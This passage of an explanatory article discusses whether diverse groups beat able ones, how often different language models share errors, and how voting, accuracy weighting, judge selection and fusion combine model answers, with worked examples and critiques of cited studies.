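The agents that do best on a random landscape are mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues scored all 1,320 agents on pairs of random landscapes and found a correlation of only 0.16 between an agent's two scores. An expert should do well on new problems of the same kind, but the best agents on one random landscape generally don't do well on another.

To model expertise, Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the points with random values. With a factor of 4, the correlation between an agent's scores on two landscapes rose to 0.98. The best agents nearly always had the number 1 in their rules, which lets them climb a slope step by step, and usually 12, which can take them across a valley.

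The group of the best beat the random group when the factor was above about 4, but the margin was small. At a factor of 6, the group of the best scored 76.0 out of 100 and the random group scored 75.6. Portable skill was not enough to reverse the result, since random groups still won at a factor of 1, where the correlation was already 0.89.

Other changes to the model favour diversity again. With a smoothing factor of 8, random groups beat groups of the best agents once the rules could include steps of up to 24. As a rough guide, random groups did better when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. The best agents still relied on a few step lengths, while random agents used more of the range. In *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, Hankins, Muldoon and colleagues (2023) likewise expect random groups to be more diverse than groups of experts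 when the landscape is rugged and there are many possible search rules.

How the members work together also matters. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, and the next round starts from the best point found. Hong and Page had reported no apparent difference between relays and tournaments, but Grim and colleagues found that tournaments favoured random groups. In tournaments of nine agents, every mixture of top performers and random agents beat both kinds of unmixed group, and mixtures with three or four top performers did especially well. The charts rescale the scores so that the best group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so they don't show how large the gain was. Top performers had more of an advantage in smaller groups.

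Romaniega also proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by changing the assumptions so that members can disagree and one can reverse another's move. In the four-solution example, an agent that moved the group from c back to b would undo Agent 2's work and could leave the two in deadlock. Under the new assumptions, a less diverse group whose members never make a solution worse does better at reaching the best solution than a fully diverse group that gives up as little ability as possible. Romaniega does not present this as a finding about real groups. The two theorems differ mainly in whether a diverse member can make a solution worse, which Hong and Page assume cannot happen.

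Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

### From searching to voting

Hong and Page's model shows that the best team need not consist of the best individuals, provided that members can build on one another's partial progress and can all recognise an improvement. Several AI models repairing a program might meet these conditions if reliable tests showed whether each change had helped.

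Agents in a vote can't build on each other's partial progress. If all three agents in the small example start from b, their separate answers are b, c and b. A majority vote returns b, while a relay reaches d, which no agent would have found alone. A relay can therefore succeed where every member fails alone, but a vote's accuracy can't exceed the panel's oracle accuracy.

With only two options, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, so it cannot apply to a yes-or-no question such as whether the tenant's letter will arrive in time. The theorem requires some agent to be able to move from the wrong option to the right one. But that agent then gets the right answer from either starting point, which the theorem assumes no agent can do.

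Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, builds a separate model for votes, based on Condorcet's theorem. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. A group is more diverse if π is lower. It is more competent if its members' own judgement favours the right option over any wrong one by a larger average margin, d. Suppose that one group raises its margin by g while another lowers its probability of copying. The second group has the better guaranteed minimum accuracy if it lowers π by at least

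g(1 − π)/(1 + d)

With π = 0.2, d = 0.5 and g = 0.1, the required reduction is about 0.053, so cutting the chance of copying from 20 percent to below 14.7 percent helps more than raising the margin from 50 to 60 percentage points. This compares worst cases, in which the leader may favour only wrong options. If the leader is usually right, copying can help, and the less diverse group may be more accurate in practice.

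## How often different models make the same mistake

Voting improves accuracy most when the members fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers when they fail together. Language models from different companies often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. Researchers have measured this on tens of thousands of questions, mostly multiple-choice ones, where matching wrong answers are easy to identify.

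### Agreement between wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's HELM, had 71 models answering 14,042. For the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

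For the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues took each pair of models, kept only the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. This excludes agreement on right answers, which any two accurate models will show. HELM's questions have four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 percent of the time. Most of Hugging Face's questions have ten options, and the average there was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. On the CVs, the models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

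Some pairs were practically duplicates. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A panel containing both would count the same mistakes twice.

On HELM, a shared company added only 2 percentage points to the agreement between models. Accuracy had a larger effect. The fitted equation predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both miss, compared with 60 percent for two average models. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8.

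Other comparisons disagree about how much it helps to use models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examines models that judge other models' answers, reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found a clearer difference on medical exam questions, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Using models from several companies may therefore make errors less correlated, but the errors are still far from independent.

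Models can also fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer, especially when the answer is a number. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations and checked their answers with the company Omni's calculators. The models tended to be right or wrong on the same questions, with correlations between pairs of 0.38 to 0.65. One task asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5 percent interest, compounded weekly. Two models correctly answered $53,892.27 and the other three gave three different amounts, so the most common answer was right even though most of the models were wrong.

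Correlations between forecast errors are harder to interpret, because unpredictable events produce them even when forecasters share no false belief. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. But two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have an error correlation of 1. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

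### Why the same wrong answer?

The usual explanation is that the models learned from much the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three possible causes: all large models train on the public internet, companies adjust them with human feedback in similar ways, and they share a basic design, the transformer. These are conjectures, and testing them would require training similar models on separate data and checking whether their errors diverged.

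Questions can also produce matching errors. If 90 percent of the wrong answers to a question are option C, two models that both choose C may have nothing special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares a pair's agreement with how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match.

The finding about accuracy may partly reflect which questions the models get wrong. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, and those may have the most tempting wrong options. When two accurate models both fail, they could then choose the same wrong answer more often, even if they were no more alike than less accurate models. Matching errors make the vote fail in either case, but if a tempting option causes them, replacing one accurate model with another may not help.

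*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which all four models in a panel gave the same answer and were marked wrong. It attributes four of the six cases to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one case, all four models gave the energy released or absorbed in forming a compound as 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The official answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units.

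Sometimes the official answer may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, for which the answer key listed B but all four models chose D. The paper lists flawed questions, shared misconceptions and similar training as possible causes of shared errors.

The multiple-choice format is another cause. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their results followed the option's letter rather than its content. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain why strong models agree.

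### The co-failure ceiling

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often an entire panel fails, which pairwise figures don't show. This co-failure rate, β, was calculated for a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that cost a few cents for roughly a million words.

The ceiling of 1 − β applies to any rule that returns one of the members' answers, because there is no right answer to return when every member is wrong. This includes votes and routers (programs that choose a model for each question).

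A vote or router can therefore improve on the panel's best member by at most the share of questions that member gets wrong, minus β. If the best model fails on 16.4 percent of questions and all the models fail together on 5.2 percent, the limit is 11.2 points. Averaging and fusion can exceed this limit because they can produce an answer that no member gave.

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which member to trust on each question. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best router achieved about 9 percent of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another router, a language model given information about each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

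### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal β

Two panels can have the same accuracy and the same correlation ρ between every pair of members, but differ in β. The example below uses the numbers from Chen's proof. Each panel has three models and answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | No model | Model 1 |
| 26–50 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 2 |
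| 51–75 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 3 |
| 76–100 | Models 2 and 3 | All three models |

In both panels, each model is wrong on 50 questions and each pair is wrong together on 25. Independent errors would produce the same overlap (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so ρ is 0 for every pair. But at least one member of panel A is right on every question, while all members of panel B are wrong on the last 25. β is therefore 0 for panel A and 0.25 for panel B, a difference that no calculation based only on pairs could detect.

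Panel A has the higher oracle accuracy but the worse majority vote. Its oracle accuracy is 100 percent, but a majority of its models is right only on the first 25 questions. A majority of panel B is right on 75, the most its oracle accuracy allows.

### The measured co-failure rate

All 67 models answered 330 of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, and every model got the same 17 wrong, so β = 0.052. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of 0.023, or seven to eight problems.

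To make this prediction, Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on each problem and gets the problem wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models failed together. The match was only approximate because of mathematical constraints. The prediction is the share of 400,000 simulated problems on which every score fell below its cut-off.

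A likely reason for the shortfall is that every model fails on some of the same problems. Suppose that all models fail on 5 percent of problems, and that on the rest each model fails independently 20 percent of the time. Two models then fail together on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2² = 8.8 percent of problems. Ten models fail together on just over 5 percent, and adding more can't bring the rate below 5 percent. The hidden-score calculation has no such minimum, so its prediction keeps falling as models are added. In Chen's data, a simpler version based on the average correlation was accurate for pairs but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for the full pool.

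Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the true rate could be only slightly above the prediction. Every model also failed on the same 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models in a programming test failed on the same 5 of 63 tasks. These results support the same conclusion, but the counts are even smaller.

The pool also excluded extended-reasoning versions of the models, and its best member solved only 83.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Adding a member can only lower β or leave it unchanged, so a pool that included the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 might have a much lower β on these problems.

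Whether the questions were multiple-choice made a large difference to how often every model was wrong. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA, there was no question out of 130 that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7 percent. That rate rises to 24.1 percent if an answer counts as right only when every judge accepts it, and falls to 3.8 percent if one judge is enough. The multiple-choice rate may be lower because some model in a large pool can guess the right option.

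### A limit on large votes

Correlated errors limit a vote even when β is close to zero, much as they keep the variance of an average above ρσ². Turkmen and colleagues worked out the limit for yes-or-no questions using the same kind of hidden-score model. Every model has the same accuracy α, which is above one half, and every pair of hidden scores has the same correlation ρ. As the panel grows, the error rate of the best possible way of combining the answers approaches

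Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this.

Each model's hidden score has a part shared by all the models and a part unique to that model. In a very large panel, the unique parts cancel out, so the shared part determines whether most models are right. Adding more models does not change the shared part.

If each model is right 80 percent of the time, the limiting error rate is 3.0 percent for ρ = 0.2, 12.8 percent for ρ = 0.55 and 17.3 percent for ρ = 0.8. The middle value is the average correlation that Turkmen and colleagues measured among 12 models on the medical questions. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would remove only about a third of a single model's errors. (The correlation here is between hidden scores, and is usually higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers.)

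Turkmen and colleagues found that the hidden-score model closely reproduced how many of their 12 models failed at once, but Chen found that it underestimated how often all models failed together. These results are compatible because the gap Chen measured was small in small pools, and the medical test used yes-or-no questions, which are even easier to guess correctly than questions with four options.

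### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
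| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right (oracle accuracy) | 98.4% |

The majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so it would have helped a lawyer who had to pick a model blindly. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. Correlated errors did make the vote much less accurate. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

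The truth margin from the first section shows that the right answer needs more votes to win when models share the same wrong answer. If κ, the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer, is 0.87, the right answer needs 7 of the 15 models to win. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, 4 would be enough. The 87 percent figure calls for some caution because Manrique and colleagues don't report what level chance alone would produce. Depending on how they counted, a question that only one model got wrong may also have scored 100 percent.

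The oracle accuracy of 98.4 percent is no evidence that some model knew the law in each case, because at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions. Manrique and colleagues take the score to mean that the models collectively know the answer, even though no voting rule recovers it.

The five questions that every model failed did not cleanly test whether the models lacked the same knowledge, either. One referred to a document that the models did not receive, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a more specific answer.

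Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The resulting groups reflected the models' accuracy rather than which company made them, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure includes correct answers, so accurate models would be grouped together even if they never made the same mistake.

### Similar answers to open questions

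Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They scored the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output may be the cause, but say this remains unclear.

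Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that the earlier study treated as a sign of convergence. In that study's own data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

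The best-known result also holds in part for newer models. Jiang and colleagues had reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such metaphors, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river. The rest were spread across many much rarer images, with no second large cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

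Neither study shows that people's answers would be more varied than the models' answers. The river is a very old human metaphor for time, and models may repeat it only as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from paid online participants, but did not use them as a comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Copies of a single model can be even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools) that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

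Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its Claude models. The similarity can still cause practical problems. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

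## Getting different answers and combining them without discussion

A developer who wants a panel with fewer shared errors must choose what to vary among its members (the random sample, the wording of the question, the model or the evidence) and how to combine their answers into one. These choices depend on each other. A plain majority vote suits repeated samples from one model, which are all equally reliable, but it can do badly with models of unequal accuracy.

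### Rewording the question or changing the model

Rosales and Miret compared rewording the question with changing the model on three sets of yes-or-no questions. They judged a third of the questions they sampled from one set, BoolQ, to be ambiguous, so different readings might well produce different answers. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each question, a single model answered all three, and the majority answer won. In the other, three different models answered the same interpretation.

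With OpenAI's models, votes across interpretations scored on average 1.4 points below the best of the three answers, and votes across models scored 3.7 points below it. With Meta's Llama models, votes across interpretations averaged 11.1 points above the best answer, and votes across models averaged 10.5 points below it. Rosales and Miret conclude that rewording works better than combining different models.

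The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. GPT-4 was the best member of the mixed OpenAI panel on two of the three sets, and it is hard for a panel with two weaker models to beat. On BoolQ, GPT-4 scored 80.4 percent when it answered the original question, compared with 77.9 percent for the vote across its interpretations and 77.3 percent for the vote across models. Answering the original question also worked best on StrategyQA. Rewording helped GPT-4 only on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, where it raised the score from 68.5 to 81.8 percent.

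The Llama figures are also inconsistent. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 answered the three interpretations correctly 9, 7 and 8 percent of the time, so at most 24 percent of the questions received any correct answer. A vote over those answers could not score higher than that, yet the reported score is 54 percent. The votes and the single answers were probably scored differently.

### The mixture-of-agents dispute

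*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a layered form of fusion. Several models, called proposers, answer a request. Each model in the next layer receives all of these answers, with an instruction to combine them into one high-quality response. After the last layer, a single model, called the aggregator, writes the final answer.

Mixing models seemed to help. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model based on GPT-4 compares answers with GPT-4's own, a mixture of six open models had a win rate of 59.1 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for the best of the six alone.

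Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain required different models. They kept the same aggregator but gave it six answers from the strongest proposer. This design, which they called Self-MoA, had a win rate of 65.7 percent. The other five proposers had win rates of only 25 to 44 percent alone, so including them had added variety but lowered the quality of the answers.

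Li and colleagues then tried 13 mixtures of three small models on exam questions, code and competition mathematics. Each model was the best at one of these subjects. On every test, six samples from the specialist in that subject beat every mixture, though by only 0.1 points on the exam questions. That comparison assumes the developer knows which specialist to use. When one model had to handle all three subjects, six samples from the best all-rounder averaged 59.7 percent, and two of the mixtures scored slightly higher, at 59.9 and 60.0.

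The aggregator could also be the weak point. On mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6 percent alone, and a general model combining six of its answers scored 68.4 percent.

Diversity did help when the proposers' quality stayed the same. Across about 70 combinations of models and sampling temperatures, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points in the fused answer, compared with 2.6 to 4.7 points for the same increase in the proposers' average accuracy. But more diverse sets of proposers were usually weaker.

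Chen (2026) found that a majority vote of three models not matched for accuracy did worse on average than its best member, by 10 points on hard questions and by 2 on an easier mix. Chen then compared six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent against repeated samples from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated samples. With three answers on each side, the mixed panel beat the repeated samples by 2.7 points on average, with a range of 1.0 to 5.0 points over 60 ways of splitting the data.

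On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where the models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was smaller (2.0 points) and not statistically significant, and Chen treats the benefit as supported in only one setting. Similar accuracy also does not guarantee that a mixture of models will beat repeated samples from one model. Li and colleagues mixed two models that scored 66.2 and 66.4 percent alone on exam questions. The mixture scored 70.7 percent, between the results for six samples of one model (69.0) and six of the other (71.3).

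The 2024 and 2025 results are therefore compatible, because mixing models beat a single answer from the best model but often did worse than combining several answers from that model. A mixed panel is most likely to beat one model's repeated answers when its members are about equally accurate and share fewer errors than those repeated answers do.

### One set of answers, five rules

Suppose the tenant asks four models whether notice posted on 30 April will arrive in time. The right answer is no, because of the five-day posting clause. Models A, B and C answer yes. Model D answers no and cites the clause. Model B also advises the tenant to get proof of posting, which no other model mentions. The table shows the results of applying five rules to these answers. The second and third rules use the accuracies and predictions given below.

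| Rule | Result | D's clause | B's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | Lost | Lost |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | No | Lost | Lost |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Lost | Lost |
| Selection by a judge model | One model's full answer | Kept if the judge picks D | Kept if the judge picks B |
| Fusion | A new answer | May survive | May survive |

A vote can count several answers from each model instead of one. Suppose four models each answer a question eight times. A, B and C each answer yes five times and no three times, while D answers no every time. If each model gets one vote for its most frequent answer, yes wins by three to one. If all 32 answers are counted, no wins by 17 to 15, because the count includes the nine no answers from A, B and C.

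Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, measured the value of this information with nine small models and 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. One vote per model scored 63.0 percent, and adding up eight samples from each model scored 71.4. Reducing each model's eight samples to its most common answer scored only 63.1, so almost all of the improvement came from keeping the split within each model's answers.

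### Weighting votes by accuracy

An accuracy-weighted vote gives more say to models that are right more often. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options:

weight = ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and a model that does worse than random gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

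If A, B and C answer yes to a question and D answers no, the result depends on how accurate each one is. If A, B and C are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, each has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, for a total of 1.22. If D is right 80 percent of the time, its weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so D outvotes the other three. The probabilities give the same result. The chance of these four answers is 0.4³ × 0.8 = 0.0512 if the right answer is no, and 0.6³ × 0.2 = 0.0432 if it is yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, no now has a probability of 54 percent.

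If D's accuracy were 75 percent, its weight would be 1.10 and it would lose. The weights reflect past performance, so finding the clause does not increase D's weight.

Ai and colleagues prove that no other rule using the same accuracies and answers is right more often on average, provided the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Shared errors break this condition. If A, B and C were copies that always gave the same answer, the formula would still count all three votes, even though together they would provide only as much evidence as one. Counting them as one vote would raise the probability that the right answer is no to 73 percent.

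Measuring accuracy normally requires questions with known answers, but Rozza and colleagues estimated it from the pattern of agreement between models. Their procedure starts with a provisional estimate of each model's reliability and uses these estimates to calculate how probable each answer is. It then resets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

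These weights, combined with the sample counts, scored 76.9 percent, compared with 76.2 for weights based on known answers. The difference was not statistically significant once Rozza and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in fitting the weights. The best single model scored 75.0 percent, or 75.3 with repeated sampling on the mathematics questions. Most of the panel's lead came from the mathematics questions, where that model was weak and another was strong.

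The method treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so shared errors are a danger here too. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but a version of the method that allowed for this scored slightly lower. The method also gave its winning answers far too high a probability, averaging 99 percent when only 77 percent of them were right.

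### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues published the "surprisingly popular" rule, which is designed for questions that most people get wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer whose actual share of the votes exceeds its predicted share by the most.

For instance, 65 percent of a group might answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the group predicts on average that 75 percent will. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, whereas people who think it is Philadelphia have no such reason to expect disagreement.

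In the lease example, suppose A, B and C each predict that 90 percent of answers will be "yes". D predicts 80 percent, because the clause is easy to miss. The average prediction is 87.5 percent, but only 75 percent of the models answered "yes", so "no" wins. But in a panel this small, a single mistaken dissenter could win in the same way.

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to models without asking them for predictions. Instead, they used many earlier questions to calculate how often one model gives a particular answer when another gives a particular answer. Given their assumptions, the right answer has a smaller average lead with this rule than with a majority vote.

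In their example, four models answer yes-or-no questions. Two are always right and two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two to two. The accurate models always agree, so each one's answer can be predicted exactly from the other's. Their agreement is therefore unsurprising under the rule, which picks the guessers' answer instead. Overall, the rule is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for a majority vote with random tie-breaking.

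Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule. Their inverse version predicts each model's answer from the answers that the other models did not give, which makes the accurate models' agreement look surprising. It is right every time in the example. In a simulation with four models that were 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions, the original rule scored 79.9 percent, a majority vote 85.1 and the inverse rule 90.5. Outside these assumptions, the inverse rule would also reward the predictable agreement of models that share mistakes.

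### How often a right minority wins

Rozza and colleagues separated the questions on which the right answer got the most votes from those on which at least one model gave the right answer but it tied for first or lost. The second group made up about a third of all the questions.

| Rule | All questions | Right answer led | Right answer present but not leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% | 100% | 6.2% |
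| Inverse surprisingly popular | 69.1% | 98.5% | 27.4% |
| Sample counts, equal weights | 71.4% | 96.8% | 37.2% |
| Weights from known answers, one vote each | 73.0% | 95.9% | 43.9% |
| Estimated weights with sample counts | 76.9% | 95.7% | 55.5% |

The majority vote's 6.2 percent comes from lucky tie-breaks. Every other rule gets a few answers wrong that the majority had right, and gets many more right that the majority had wrong. The balance is unusually favourable here because the panel's many weak models left its majority vote 12 points below its best member. Even the last rule's accuracy was far below the panel's oracle accuracy of 94.3 percent.

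The gains were smaller with stronger and more equal models. Ai and colleagues combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4o, and estimated how much weight to give each model without using an answer key. The weighted vote beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three sets of questions. On MMLU exam questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the right answer could get at most two of the four votes, and weighting raised accuracy from 17.2 to 24.8 percent.

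### Letting a judge choose

A judge model can read the answers and return one of them in full. In the lease example, a judge that picks D keeps both the right answer and the clause. Judging also works for essays and plans, where voting doesn't because no two answers match.

How good does the judge have to be? Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a simple formula. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, O the average quality of the best answer to each question, and s the judge's skill. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

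M + s(O − M)

A judge that picks at random has s = 0, and one that always finds the best answer has s = 1. If the best single model has quality B, choosing from the panel beats it only when

s > (B − M)/(O − M)

In the test of 15 models on Colombian law, a judge would have needed a skill above (90.5 − 74.6)/(98.4 − 74.6) = 0.67 to beat the best model. The majority vote had a skill of 0.41.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also ran an experiment with 42 tasks, including coding, fiction, ethics and summarising. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one answer. Three smaller models then compared the answers in pairs and chose one. In a second version, the three models that wrote the answers voted for the best one, and in a third, Claude Sonnet merged the answers into one. The judges compared each result with a single answer from Opus, so a score of 0.5 means no improvement.

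| Arrangement | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, judges choose | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three models, authors vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Three models, Sonnet fuses | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three answers from Opus, judges choose | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The independent figures come from two models that took no part in selecting the answers. They are more trustworthy than the original judges' figures, because those judges had scored answers they chose. Maryanskyy and colleagues left out a third model, which had rated 99.6 percent of its comparisons as ties.

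The order of the arrangements barely changed, but fusion may have done poorly because Sonnet, a less capable model than Opus, wrote every fused answer. The experiment therefore compared Sonnet's writing with Opus's as well as fusion with selection.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate further, to 0.93 with the original judges and 0.73 with the independent ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. However, they had not planned this comparison. The swap also both removed GPT-5.4 and added Haiku, so it is unclear which change raised the win rate.

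Selection and fusion can also be combined. LLM-Blender, a 2023 system, uses a trained model to compare candidate answers in pairs, then has another model fuse the highest-ranked ones. The ranking keeps poor answers away from the fusing model, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates (six make 15 pairs).

### What gets lost in blending

Fusion is the only one of the five rules that could give the tenant both D's clause and B's advice. But Azhar and Warren (*Why one AI is better than four*, Exponential View newsletter, August 2026) reported that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model. They did the work with the writer Rohit Krishnan, who had described the method in June.

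In *LLM councils show groupthink*, Krishnan (2026) had three models separately answer 16 open-ended prompts, eight about strategy and eight asking for pieces of writing. Krishnan then produced a final answer in three ways: a fourth model blended the answers, a selector picked one, or the models went through a "council". According to Language Log's *LLM Council*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had published the council design as a small web app, in which models review and rank one another's answers before a "chairman" model writes the final response.

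To count the ideas, Krishnan had Claude Sonnet break each answer into small pieces, such as a mechanism, an observation or an image. Krishnan then grouped pieces that meant the same thing. Two AI judges rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether they had survived.

Blending kept 22 percent of the highly rated ideas that only one model had, and the council kept 24 percent. One of the lost ideas, from a plan for recovering damaged data, was to ask users to confirm doubtful details, such as their address, the next time they logged in.

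The council kept about a third of the good ideas that several models had shared, so its review round seems to have favoured ideas that were already common. The selector kept about 37 percent of the ideas that came from only one model. This is only slightly more than the third that picking an answer at random would keep on average, since each of these ideas appears in exactly one of three answers. Blending preserved fewer of these rare ideas than a random pick would have.

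The selector kept only 24 percent of the shared ideas, which casts doubt on the measurements. Each shared idea appeared in at least two of the three answers, so picking an answer at random should have kept at least two thirds of them. Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas, so chance may explain part of the gap. The matching may also have missed ideas that were kept but reworded, in which case blending lost fewer ideas than measured.

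Azhar and Warren's "about a quarter" is an accurate summary of a small experiment, not a general rate of loss. A final answer has limited room, and leaving out a good idea can be sensible if it doesn't fit the rest. The missing ideas matter more to someone who wanted a range of options than to one who wanted a single coherent plan.

### How much credit diversity deserves

When fusion does improve accuracy, the improvement may not come from diversity, because the combining model might have benefited just as much from seeing one good answer. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, separated these possibilities by giving the same combining model, GPT-5.6 Luna, either no candidate answers, one candidate, the same candidate three times, or three candidates generated separately.

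Kim ran the experiment with a weaker and a stronger panel on 200 questions from FRAMES, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. The figures for one candidate and for the repeated candidate are averages over the panel's three members.
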